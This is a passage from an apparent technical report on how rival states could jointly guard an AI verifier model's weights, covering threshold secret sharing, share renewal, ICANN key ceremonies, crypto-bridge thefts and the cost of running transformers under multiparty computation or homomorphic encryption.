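The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional society of cryptographers, lost a key in this way in 2025. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, the IACR has elected its board since 2010 with Helios, a system that encrypts votes. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the count needed all three parts, so no two trustees could read individual votes or determine the result. Voting closed on 16 November. Two trustees submitted their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his.

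The IACR voided the election and reran it from 21 November to 20 December with a two-of-three threshold, as Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung resigned as trustee. heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking themselves out. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that any two trustees could now collude. One suggested three-of-five, which can withstand two dishonest trustees or two lost keys.

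The IACR had one failure in sixteen annual elections, so 10% seems a pessimistic figure for careful people who need their keys for about a month. But the holders of the verifier's key would have to keep their shares for years, and A and B might not be able to start again as easily as the IACR did.

### Who can open the key and who can block it

So far, the holders have lost their shares by accident. A holder can also withhold one on purpose, which is the more likely problem between rivals. A simple rule determines who can do this successfully: **a group of holders can block use of the key exactly when the remaining holders can't open it.**

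To prove this, take any group G and let R be everyone else.

- If R can open the key, G can't block its use, because R can go ahead without G.
- If R can't open the key, no smaller group within R can either, since having fewer shares never helps. Every group that can open it must therefore include somebody from G. If everyone in G refuses, nobody can open the key.

If A and B want the verifier to keep working even when B refuses to cooperate, A and the neutral holders must be able to open the key without B. They could then do so in secret, even when B has refused nothing. Likewise, B can be protected against a refusal by A only if A accepts that B and the neutral holders could secretly open the key without A. This argument doesn't depend on the mathematics used to split the key and applies equally to padlocks on a cabinet, so better cryptography won't remove the constraint.

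With a two-of-two split between A and B, neither state can steal the key alone, but either can stop the verifier. If B expects the next verdict to expose a secret laboratory, it can withhold its share. This arrangement makes sense only if both states fear theft much more than losing the verifier.

A two-of-three split with a neutral party, N, as the third holder removes each rival's veto. If B refuses, A and N can reconstruct the key. But they can also do this without B's knowledge, so A needs to corrupt only N to steal the model. The Crypto AG case showed that a neutral country's intelligence service can work with a foreign one for decades without its own ministers knowing.

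Adding neutral holders makes it harder for either rival to steal the key or block its use. In a three-of-five split among A, B and three neutral states, A has to win over two neutrals to steal the key, and B has to win over two to block its use. But the three neutrals together have enough shares to use the key without either rival. They might do this for a good reason, such as checking a suspicious verdict while both rivals are refusing to cooperate, or they might want a frontier model of their own.

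Raising the threshold to four would prevent the neutrals from opening the key alone. But B could then block any opening with the help of just one neutral, because two refusals would leave only three shares.

Shamir also suggested giving more shares to the more important members of an organisation. In one of his examples, a company president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each executive one. A and B could take two shares each, give one to each of the three neutrals, and set the threshold at four of the seven. A and B could then recover the key together, and either could recover it with two neutrals, but the three neutrals could not recover it alone because they would hold only three shares.

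The table compares these arrangements, again assuming a 10% chance that a thief compromises each holder and a 10% chance that each holder loses everything they hold.

| Split | Help A needs to steal the key | Help B needs to block its use | Can the neutrals open it alone? | Theft | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-of-two | B | None | There are none | 1% | 19% |
| Two-of-three, one neutral | The neutral | The neutral | No | 2.8% | 2.8% |
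| Three-of-five, three neutrals | Two neutrals | Two neutrals | Yes | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four-of-five, three neutrals | All three neutrals | One neutral | No | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| Four-of-seven, two shares per rival | Two neutrals | Two neutrals | No | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The four-of-seven split seems the best of these for two hostile states. It is slightly more exposed to thieves than three-of-five, because someone who robs both A and B gets four shares, but it doesn't let the neutrals take the model for themselves.

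A and B can each still have a veto over updates, as they would with identical copies. If one of them blocks an update, the old verifier keeps running, but blocking the decryption key leaves nobody with a verifier.

### Checking the shares

The machine that splits the key could hand out a bad share because of a fault or tampering. Suppose A rigs the machine so that B's share is a random number. Everything looks normal until A refuses to cooperate and B and N discover that their shares produce the wrong key.

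Verifiable secret sharing lets the holders check for this at the start without showing one another their shares. In a method that Paul Feldman published in 1987, the machine also publishes a disguised version of the line. For the line 7 + 3x, it could publish 2⁷ and 2³ modulo 23, which are 13 and 8. B's share at x = 2 should be 2, and B can check it as follows:

- Raising 2 to the power of the share gives 2² = 4.
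- Combining the published numbers gives 13 × 8² = 832, which is also 4 modulo 23.

The two results match because 2 raised to the power 7 + 3x equals 2⁷ × (2³)ˣ. They still match when the shares are taken modulo 11, because the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps modulo 23. If the machine had given B a 6, the first result would have been 18, and B would have complained.

With numbers this small, anyone can work out from the 13 that the secret is 7. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do this, but the secrecy depends on the problem staying hard, and a large quantum computer could solve it. Torben Pedersen's 1991 variant avoids this weakness by mixing a second random curve into the published numbers, so that they reveal nothing about the secret however much computing power an attacker has. Someone who solved the hard problem could still fool the check, but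 only while the machine was handing out the shares. Pedersen's version is therefore the better choice for a file that will sit in vaults for years.

These checks prove that the shares fit together, but they don't prove that the resulting key decrypts the right file. The engineers therefore need to decrypt the file once before they destroy the machine, and compare its hash with the one in the treaty. They should also record a hash of each share. If B later submits a false share to spoil a recovery while appearing to cooperate, the mismatch will identify B.

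### Renewing the shares

A thief might steal A's share this year and N's five years later. To guard against this, the holders can periodically replace all the shares without changing the secret. Shamir points out that this requires only a new curve with the same value at x = 0.

In the example, the holders could add the line 5x, which is zero at x = 0, to the original 7 + 3x. The new line is 7 + 8x, and the shares 10, 2 and 5 become 4, 1 and 9. A thief with A's old share of 10 and N's new share of 9 would calculate a slope of 5 and a secret of 5 instead of 7.

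The holders can replace their shares without putting the key together. Each holder picks a random line that is zero at x = 0 and privately sends every other holder the line's value at that holder's x-coordinate. Each holder then adds the values they received, and their own line's value at their own x-coordinate, to their old share to get a new one, and deletes the old share and the values. In a two-of-three split, each holder can work out the sum of the lines from the total they added, but this reveals nothing about the key, because the sum is zero at x = 0 whatever the key is.

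Suppose each share in a two-of-three split has a 10% chance of theft every year. Without renewal, a thief has a 72% chance of collecting two shares within ten years. Renewing the shares yearly reduces this to 25%, and renewing them monthly reduces it to 2.7%, because the thief then has to obtain two shares in the same month.

These figures apply only if the holders delete their old shares. Anyone with two old shares from the same period can still recover the key, so a forgotten backup undoes much of the benefit. Renewal also doesn't help once someone has recovered the key. A and B can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the thief can still use the old key on any old copy of the file. The more widely A and B have spread the encrypted copies, the less likely they are to find and destroy them all.

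### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) has experience dividing control over an important key. It coordinates the system that translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered a translation in transit, and the chain of signatures starts with a single root key. An ICANN affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), keeps this key at two sites, in California and Virginia.

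The complete key stays inside sealed devices that can sign with it but are designed not to reveal it. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate one of these devices. The officers' smartcards all have the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI publishes in its policy, so the protection comes from the locked boxes that hold the cards.

The backups use real secret sharing. PTI encrypts copies of the root key and stores them at both sites, much as A and B would store copies of the encrypted weights. With its older devices, it splits only the master key for those backups into seven shares, any five of which can recover it. The share holders come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. In 2021 the 21 outside representatives were 14 officers and seven share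 holders, according to ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop* (2021).

Each share holder has to prove once a year that they still have their share. A check like this might have revealed the IACR's problem before anyone voted. If PTI loses track of a card or backup device while moving a new key between sites, it must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. A and B should adopt both rules.

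Opening the safes and activating a device takes at least seven people in four roles. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) estimates that if 5% of trusted people are dishonest, the chance of finding a dishonest group large enough to do this is less than one in a million. The officers provide only part of that protection, because at the same rate the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%. The rest comes from also needing an administrator, a witness and two people who control the safes. A and B can't use the 5% figure, since each should assume that the other would cheat if it could.

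The ceremonies are also public. The one in California on 12 August 2026 was broadcast live, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, logs, and a hash of the signing computer's operating system. A and B would have to keep some of this secret, but engineers from both states could attend every opening and keep their own recordings.

The timing is harder to copy. The ceremonies happen about four times a year, and PTI's policy only requires it to be able to arrange one with 30 days' notice. That schedule works because PTI can make signatures months before anyone needs them. In April 2020, when the pandemic kept the outside representatives from travelling, PTI changed the policy to allow signatures even further ahead. The verifier can't produce verdicts in advance, because the evidence doesn't exist yet. If the treaty requires an answer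 within 72 hours, the share holders need deputies who live near the machine.

### Once the machine has the key

Shamir's original example is a company that signs its cheques electronically. Any three executives can sign a cheque by inserting their cards into a device, which recovers the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys its temporary copy. The device contains no secrets beforehand, so the company doesn't need to protect it from inspection.

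B's engineers could likewise take the verifier's computer apart before the shares arrive. But once the computer has recovered the key and decrypted the file, the readable weights stay in its memory while it examines the evidence. Whoever controls the computer can copy the weights, or just the 32-byte key, which is enough to decrypt any of the stored copies. ICANN's sealed devices avoid this problem because signing is a task small enough to do internally, but they are far too small to run a model with 500 billion weights.

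Each recovery of the key creates another opportunity for theft. If every recovery had a 1% chance of leaking the key, a treaty with a dozen verdicts a year would have about an 11% chance of at least one leak each year, whatever the threshold. Leaving the computer running between verdicts would avoid repeated recoveries, but the weights would be readable all year.

If several parties ran the model jointly on encrypted or divided weights, A and B would not need to recover the key. Otherwise, the location of the computer that recovers it matters as much as the number of shares. If that computer is in A's building, A could get the whole model the first time B and N contribute their shares to answer a legitimate question, even if they had guarded those shares well.

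## When the holders of shares are not independent

The odds for a split key assume that stealing one holder's share doesn't make it easier to steal the next, which the mathematics can't guarantee. On that assumption, if State A's share and State B's share each have a 10% chance of being stolen, the chance of a thief getting both is 1%. But if having A's share raises the chance of getting B's to 50%, the chance of losing both is 5%.

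A first victim often helps attackers reach a second. In June 2026 an engineer at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance downloaded a tampered software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's duties and colleagues, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September they trapped a second engineer with a fake job interview, used that engineer's computer to take over two more, and on 29 October stole about $6.3 billion.

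### The Ronin bridge

The theft from Ronin, a network that Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity, is a clear example of a threshold scheme failing. A "bridge" let players move cryptocurrency between Ronin and Ethereum, a larger network. Nine computers called validators each had a signing key, and the bridge paid out when five of them signed. On 23 March 2022 a thief forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth one dollar, for a total of about $620 million.

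Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's post-mortem, *Back to Building*, explains that the attacker compromised one employee through targeted phishing and from there reached all four of the company's validators, one signature short of the five needed.

The fifth signature came from the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked the DAO for help processing free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 the attacker, working from inside Sky Mavis's systems, used it to get the DAO's signature.

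Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. UPI (2022) reported that on 14 April the FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers associated with North Korea.

Ronin's validators had separate signing keys, whereas the holders of a split key have pieces of one secret. The lesson still applies because both schemes count how many holders have taken part, and neither detects whether those holders acted freely or one intruder controlled them all. A holder would repeat the DAO's mistake if its computer supplied its share whenever a trusted partner asked.

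A similar failure would be worse for the verifier. The forged withdrawals were visible on a public record, and Sky Mavis could replace its validators afterwards. Someone who copies enough shares leaves no such record and can decrypt any copy of the weights they find.

### The effective threshold

Suppose each of nine keys has an independent 5% chance of theft. The chance of losing at least five is

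Σ C(9, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁹⁻ⁱ, for i from 5 to 9,

where C(9, i) is the number of ways to choose i keys out of nine. This comes to about 0.003%. But if a single break-in opens five keys, and has the same 5% chance of happening, the risk is 5%, some 1,500 times higher.

If the DAO had revoked its permission, the thief would still have needed only Sky Mavis and any one of the five other keys. If those were independent, the chance of getting both would have been 0.05 × (1 − 0.95⁵), or 1.1%, which is about 340 times the figure for nine independent keys.

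The effective threshold is the smallest number of separate compromises that gives a thief enough shares, and it is more useful than the official threshold. If each compromise opens a set of shares, the effective threshold is the smallest number of these sets that together contain at least k different shares, where k is the official threshold. Ronin had an official threshold of five, but its effective threshold was one, and would have been two without the forgotten permission.

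The effective threshold ignores how hard each compromise is. One vault with a 0.1% risk of theft is safer than two offices with a 10% risk each, even though a thief must rob both offices. The threshold is best used to find the weak point in an arrangement, before asking how well that point is guarded.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) blamed the small number of validators, and Sky Mavis planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. The number was only part of the problem, because extra validators add little security if the same company runs them. Sky Mavis also raised the threshold from five to eight, which means any two stalled validators can stop withdrawals. It had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the network.

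### Harmony, Multichain and Bybit

Three later failures each had a different shared dependency. At Harmony, whose bridge lost about $100 million in June 2022, it was the operator, which stored all the keys itself. The bridge had five keys and needed only two signatures, according to Halborn. Harmony said in a statement in Security Affairs that it had encrypted each key twice and let no single machine read more than one, but the attacker still decrypted several.

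How the attacker did this is less certain. Howard (2026), in *Kill Chain*, found that much of the story, including the phishing of a developer six days earlier, rests only on Harmony's word. According to Merkle Science's *Hack Track*, Harmony responded by requiring four signatures out of five. This makes a thief do more work inside the company, but the effective threshold remains one as long as one operator stores all the keys.

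The crypto bridge Multichain used multiparty computation, in which several computers use a key jointly without putting it together, but it still depended on one person, its chief executive, Zhaojun. After Chinese police took Zhaojun away on 21 May 2023, the team found that the people running the computers had lost access and that all the servers were in Zhaojun's personal cloud account, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023). The Block reports that the police also had Zhaojun's computers, phones and wallet recovery phrases.

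Nobody else on the team could log in. In July an unknown party moved $130 million out of the project, and Zhaojun's sister moved about $107 million more, apparently to protect it, before the police arrested her too. *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, summarises the team's account of these events. If the account is right, a single arrest led to both a loss of access and a probable theft.

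The weak point at the exchange Bybit was its signing software. Several employees had to approve each transfer from the main reserves, and they all used a platform from another company, Safe{Wallet}. Safe told The Hacker News that one of its developers had downloaded a malicious project on 4 February 2025 (*Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist*, 2025). The attackers used the developer's access to alter the web page on which Bybit's employees reviewed transfers. The page worked normally except when Bybit was about to make a transfer. NCC Group explains that the employees thought they were approving a routine transfer but were handing over control of the wallet.

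The thieves took about $1.5 billion, and the first forensic investigation found no compromise of Bybit's own systems, according to DL News. The theft would still have worked if the signers had all been honest, careful and strangers to one another. Holders of a verifier's key could be tricked the same way if their screens showed a request to examine one dossier while the software sent their shares to somebody else.

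### Dependencies between states

Shares held by different states can still have weaknesses in common. Two neutral shareholders may belong to the same alliance or rely on the same foreign intelligence service, so that one request could obtain both shares. If they back up their shares with the same cloud provider, they both depend on the government that can give that provider orders. If every holder uses the same type of security device, a flaw in the device or a secret key kept by its maker could expose all the shares.

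The table shows the effective threshold for splits among A, B and three neutral states. It gives separate figures for an outsider, who starts with no shares, and for A, which starts with at least one. The last two columns assume that two of the neutral states use the same provider.

| Split | Outsider | State A | Outsider, shared provider | State A, shared provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-of-five | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
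| Four-of-seven, each rival's two shares in one vault | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Four-of-seven, each rival's two shares kept apart | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Four-of-five | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The four-of-seven split looks worse if A is willing to steal, although it seemed the best choice for two hostile states when the question was whose help A would need. A already has two shares and could get the other two it needs with one burglary of B's vault. B can put its shares under separate agencies in separate cities, but Harmony's experience suggests checking that no administrator or computer network connects them. If B can't keep them separate, three-of-five protects better against A, although it lets the three neutrals reconstruct the key on their own.

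Requiring four of the five shares protects best against theft, but it lets one rival and one neutral holder together block use of the key. A and B would be accepting lower availability in exchange for greater secrecy, as Ronin did when it raised its threshold.

Temporary arrangements are easy to overlook because everyone expects them to end. Suppose the machine is in N, and all five holders station deputies in N's capital with their shares to avoid delaying verdicts. N's police could then seize all seven shares of a four-of-seven split in one night, however far apart the five governments are. Each deputy should therefore carry an encrypted share, and the holder should send the code to decrypt it only after checking the request.

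### Auditing for dependence

For each share, the engineers can list everything whose failure would expose it: the building, the device, the software, the administrators, any backups, and anyone entitled to act for the holder. A computer can then search for the smallest combination of failures that would expose enough shares. If the lists contain thirty different items, there are only 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to check, so the search is trivial, but it is hard to make the lists complete.

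A list of owners would have shown that Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's validators, but could easily have left out the DAO's old permission. Engineers would have been more likely to find it in a drill, where they treat one holder as captured and see what else they can reach with that holder's access. Anyone who had tried this at Sky Mavis in January 2022 could have obtained a fifth signature.

Even a good audit can't prove that no dependence remains. Two Swiss police investigations failed to reveal who owned Crypto AG. The effective threshold that A and B calculate is therefore an upper limit on the true one.

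The auditors can also become a shared dependency. An inspector who visits every vault learns where the shares are and who guards them, which is the kind of information Binance's attackers took from their first victim. A and B could send a different team to each holder and let the teams exchange only the names of suppliers, administrators and deputies. The teams would miss some connections, such as two buildings on the same private network, but this seems safer than having one team inspect every vault.

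Delegations need expiry dates. In the Binance theft, the attackers got the exchange's main Ethereum wallet to sign an instruction that put the wallet under the control of their program. Donnelly (2026), in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, points out that such an instruction lasts until the wallet's key signs a cancellation, and that changing keys doesn't undo it. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that Binance lost time because it had to invent procedures for revoking access during the attack. The verifier's shareholders should rehearse revoking access. Renewing the shares every month would also end some delegations automatically, since a share lent to a deputy in November would be useless by January unless somebody deliberately renewed it.

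To guard against a trick like the one at Bybit, each holder should check the exact request on a second device that runs its own government's software. Using different software for each holder is less risky with a split key than with readable copies of the weights. If the threshold is at least two shares and the other holders are secure, a thief who breaks into one badly protected holder still won't have enough shares.

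### Are rivals the most independent holders?

A and B may seem to be ideal holders of the key shares because they are so independent of each other. They have separate armies, police and intelligence services, and neither would lend the other its share for convenience. A private company would struggle to find two holders so unlikely to collude. If A and B did agree to combine their shares, this would usually not be theft, because both would have consented.

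This is a good argument for giving both rivals shares, and it mostly holds against outsiders. But hostile states can still buy the same equipment. India and Pakistan were both customers of Crypto AG, so both depended on its hidden owners. A and B may likewise use the same chips or free software library without either having chosen it because the other did.

Hostility also gives each rival a motive to steal the other's share. Unlike an ordinary thief, A already has one share, a large intelligence service and years of practice at spying on B. The 10% risk of theft assumed for B's share may be reasonable if the thieves are criminals but far too low if the thief is A.

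Refusals are even less independent. Suppose A and B each have a 10% chance of withholding their shares in a given year. If they decided independently, both would do so in only 1% of years. If either refusal provokes the other, the chance of both is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In a four-of-seven split, the three neutrals would then have only three shares, one too few, and nobody would have a verifier. This would most likely happen during a crisis in which A and B need one.

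## Running the verifier without anyone holding it

Splitting the key protects the weights until a computer recovers the key and loads a terabyte of readable weights into memory. Multiparty computation (MPC) removes the need for that computer. Its protocols let several parties compute a result together without revealing their secret inputs to one another. State A, State B and perhaps N would each keep shares of the weights, run the model together on those shares, and reconstruct only the final YES or NO. The evidence would also enter as shares, so A could submit laboratory notebooks and B could submit satellite photographs without showing them to each other.

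### Adding and multiplying with shares

Parties can compute on shares from Shamir's scheme, but many systems use simpler shares that add up to the secret. Suppose one weight is 6, one number from the evidence is 7, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. A machine picks 81 at random for A and gives B 25, since 81 + 25 = 106, which becomes 6. The owner of the evidence splits the 7 into 40 and 67, which add up to 107, or 7. A was equally likely to receive 81 whatever the weight was, so A learns nothing about the weight from it.

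A and B can add the two secrets without communicating. A adds its own shares and gets 121, which is 21 modulo 100, while B adds its shares and gets 92. These results add up to 113, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of the secrets 6 and 7.

Multiplication is harder, because (81 + 25) × (40 + 67) includes terms such as 81 × 67, which multiply a number only A has by a number only B has. The usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, is to prepare a "triple" beforehand, which is two random numbers and their product, each split into shares. In this example, the random numbers are 5 and 4.

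| | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6 | 81 | 25 |
| Evidence | 7 | 40 | 67 |
| First random number | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Second random number | 4 | 30 | 74 |
| Product of the random numbers | 20 | 90 | 30 |

1. A and B each subtract their share of the 5 from their share of the weight, and their share of the 4 from their share of the evidence. A gets 31 and 10, and B gets 70 and 93.
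2. They send each other these results and add them up. The totals are 101, or 1, and 103, or 3. Both now know that the weight is 1 more than the first random number and the evidence is 3 more than the second.
3. The product they want is (5 + 1) × (4 + 3), which equals 20 + 1 × 4 + 3 × 5 + 1 × 3. A works this out with its own shares as 90 + 30 + 150 + 3 = 273, or 73. B leaves out the final 3, which only one of them should add, and gets 30 + 74 + 165 = 269, or 69.
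4. The new shares, 73 and 69, make 142, or 42, which is 6 × 7.

The 1 and the 3 reveal nothing as long as neither state knows the 5 or the 4. A and B must also use each triple only once. If they used the same 5 to hide two weights, the difference between the two published numbers would equal the difference between the weights.

If N makes the triples and secretly tells A what they are, A can calculate every weight from the published numbers. A could therefore steal the model by corrupting only N, as with a two-of-three split of the key. A and B can make the triples together without N, but this takes much more computing and communication.

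### Why language models are slow to run this way

A transformer, the design behind most language models, alternates between multiplying large tables of weights by the previous layer's outputs and applying non-linear steps that compare, bend or rescale the results. In an ordinary run, the multiplications take most of the effort. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that under cryptography the non-linear steps take most of the effort, because each needs several rounds of messages. For a multiplication, the parties can mask a whole table at once and exchange everything in a single round.

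The servers can only add and multiply shares. They can't directly check whether a number is greater than 3, because that depends on the whole number, which nobody has. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a system from the Chinese company Ant Group, handles one common non-linear step, GELU, by replacing it with 0 for inputs below −4, the input itself above 3, and two polynomials in between. The servers calculate all the pieces and multiply the unwanted ones by a secret 0, because choosing only the right piece would reveal roughly how large the secret number is. The largest error is about 0.014, and in tests on six small language models the results were almost the same as in an ordinary run.

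A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The parties therefore must compute every layer again for each token, using new triples each time.

The shares also take up more space than the original weights. PUMA converts each number to 64 bits, splits it into three shares and gives each of three servers two of them, so the verifier's terabyte would become eight terabytes on each server.

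### Parties who follow the protocol and parties who cheat

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of untrustworthy party. An honest-but-curious party runs the agreed software correctly but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. A cheating party, which the literature calls malicious, may send anything.

A can cheat without knowing any of the weights. In the example above, it can change the answer from 42 to 43 by reporting its final share as 74 instead of 73. It can change a verdict the same way. If 1 means YES and 0 means NO, and A knows it is guilty, it can add 99 to its share to turn the YES into a NO.

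One standard defence attaches a tag to every secret value. Suppose the tag is the value multiplied by 7, and A and B hold the 7 only as shares. The 42 then has a tag of 294, or 94 in two digits. To change the 42 to 43 without B noticing, A also has to add 7 to the tag, but it doesn't know the 7. With two digits A could guess it one time in a hundred, but real systems use numbers so large that a guess is almost certain to fail. The weights have tags too, so neither state can alter the model by altering its own shares.

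Rival states need protection against cheating. The honest-but-curious standard doesn't provide it, because it assumes that A runs the agreed software, and B cannot check that it does. Most research still makes this assumption. Of the 62 systems for running transformers privately that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties, 4 allow for cheating, and 3 are unclear. Zhou and colleagues likewise observe that work on cryptographic inference assumes a curious provider. The assumption is reasonable for a company that would lose its customers if they caught it cheating, but much less so for a state hiding a weapons programme.

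*Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) considers a setting closer to a treaty, in which organisations that distrust one another secret-share their models and answer questions together. Participants can range from honest-but-curious to malicious, but the paper assumes that collusion is too limited for anyone to see everything, which A and B would have to arrange themselves.

Protection against cheating adds tags, checks and more demanding preparation. It is unclear how much this slows a large model. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system that withstands cheating and runs a transformer block up to 5.3 times as fast as earlier systems of that kind. On BERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019, the paper reports speeds comparable to or better than those of leading honest-but-curious systems. This is encouraging, but the comparison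 covers only the online phase, after the parties have prepared their random numbers, and both models are thousands of times smaller than the verifier.

Adding parties increases the message traffic. According to *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), earlier cheating-proof systems suffer a "performance collapse" on large models, partly because the messages for non-linear steps grow with the square of the number of parties. Going from two parties to five would then multiply that traffic by about six. In SMASH the traffic grows only in proportion to the number of parties, so the same change would multiply it by 2.5. This would make it easier for A and B to include three neutral states.

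### Either of two parties can stop the computation

Tags cannot make a party send its next message. If A and B have one share each and A switches off its server, B is left with numbers that look random and gets no verdict. The protocol protects the weights from theft and modification, but it does not stop either party from blocking the other's access.

A can also wait until it knows the verdict before it stops cooperating. In the last step, A and B exchange their shares of the verdict. If B sends its share first, A can see that the verdict is YES and then claim that its power failed instead of sending its own share.

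Better cryptography can't fully fix this. In 1986 the computer scientist Richard Cleve proved that two parties can't toss a perfectly fair coin by exchanging messages if either may quit. In any protocol with *r* rounds, one of them can bias the result by at least the order of 1/*r*. The proof uses the fact that each party needs a fallback answer in case the other quits. These fallbacks are unrelated before the first message and identical after the last, so at some point one party's must become noticeably more informative than the other's, and that party can gain by quitting then. Therefore, no general protocol can guarantee that two parties either both get the answer or both go without.

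The treaty can reduce A's incentive to quit. If it counts any interruption by A as a YES about A's own laboratories, A gains nothing by quitting to hide a YES. But B could then try to cause an interruption and blame A, so N would need to keep a record of who stopped sending.

Adding N as a third party can solve the problem if at least two of the three are honest. In PUMA's kind of sharing, any two servers together hold all the pieces, so in principle B and N could finish without A. They could also reconstruct the weights without A, which is the same trade-off as with a split key.

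### How long a verdict takes

Dong and colleagues tested PUMA on LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights. They used three large servers with a round-trip delay of 0.1 milliseconds between them, and assumed that all were honest-but-curious and that no two would collude. Nobody had run a model that large under MPC before, and the paper's headline figure was about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 2,000-token verdict, or about four pages of reasoning, would take a week. In the detailed results, the first token took 200 seconds and the second took another 164. At the second token's rate, the verdict would take just under four days.

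The best recent figure for a model of the same size comes from *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026). Two parties, each with one graphics processor, ran LLaMA-7B on 64 tokens of text in 8.9 seconds. If each new token takes one such run, 2,000 tokens take about five hours. At PUMA's speed, three years earlier, they would have taken a week, more than 30 times as long.

The comparison favors FuseFSS in several ways. FuseFSS needs a trusted dealer, and the 8.9 seconds exclude the dealer's work, which takes another 5 seconds and produces 134 gigabytes of single-use random data per run. A 2,000-token verdict would use 268 terabytes of it. Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public unless they state otherwise, so hiding them would probably take longer. Both systems assume honest-but-curious parties.

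Distance matters even more. A 1.1-second run of BERT would take 3.4 seconds on the local network that Ma and colleagues model, and 9.9 seconds on a slower connection with a 4-millisecond delay. These projections imply about 1,100 exchanges of messages per run. If the two servers were in distant capitals with a 150-millisecond delay, A and B would spend nearly three minutes per run just waiting for messages, even though BERT is thousands of times smaller than the verifier. They would do much better to put their servers next to each other.

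The verifier has 500 billion weights. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone had run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion, a record that had stood since 2024. They therefore estimated the cost for larger models by extrapolating from each system's own measurements. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a 2,000-token verdict.

| Arrangement | Time per token, 7–13 billion weights | Projected time per token, 405 billion weights | 2,000 tokens at 405 billion |
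|---|---|---|---|
| Two parties and a dealer, without the dealer's work | 23–38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 9 days |
| Three parties (PUMA) | 2.7 minutes | 2.6 hours | 7 months |
| Two parties, no dealer | 14 minutes | 13 hours | 3 years |

All three arrangements assume honest-but-curious parties on fast networks. The nine-day estimate also excludes the time to deliver the dealer's random data, which is 4.9 terabytes per token. Sending it over a ten-gigabit link would take more than an hour per token, or three months for the whole verdict. Sending the verdict's data by courier instead would take about 490 drives of 20 terabytes each.

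These projections extrapolate by a factor of 30 from a record set with 13 billion weights, so they are only a rough guide. They might be too high for a model that uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models now do. But the protocol would then have to hide which weights the model uses, because that choice depends on the evidence. Das and colleagues also warn against ranking systems by their published speeds, since only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems was directly comparable.

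Reading the evidence takes longer than writing the verdict. Ten thousand pages of records contain five million tokens, or 78,000 pieces of 64 tokens each. At FuseFSS's speed, a model with only 7 billion weights would need eight days to read them once.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate on data it can't read. B encrypts its evidence and sends it to A, A's server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and B decrypts the answer. The two sides don't need to exchange messages during the calculation, so the distance between them hardly matters.

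The calculation is slow because each encrypted number contains random noise, which grows with every multiplication. The server must regularly refresh the numbers before the noise makes them unreadable. Non-linear steps take many multiplications and so need many refreshes. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of refreshes by switching to a second kind of encryption for some of these steps, so that the server can look up the result in a table instead of calculating it. A model with 8 billion weights then takes 5.2 minutes per token on one AI chip, or 2.3 hours on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to read the evidence. A 2,000-token verdict would take about a week on the chip, as it would at PUMA's headline rate.

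A bigger problem for custody than speed is that the server in Yu and colleagues' system has the weights in readable form, and the encryption hides only the evidence. If A runs the server, it can copy the model. It can also run a different one, because the system assumes that both sides follow the protocol. Homomorphic encryption therefore improves on custody by one rival, because it stops A from reading B's satellite photographs, but it doesn't replace shared custody of the weights.

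A and B could encrypt the weights too, under a key split between them. Every multiplication would then involve two encrypted numbers instead of one, which is slower still. Either state could also refuse to help decrypt the verdict.

### Dividing the layers

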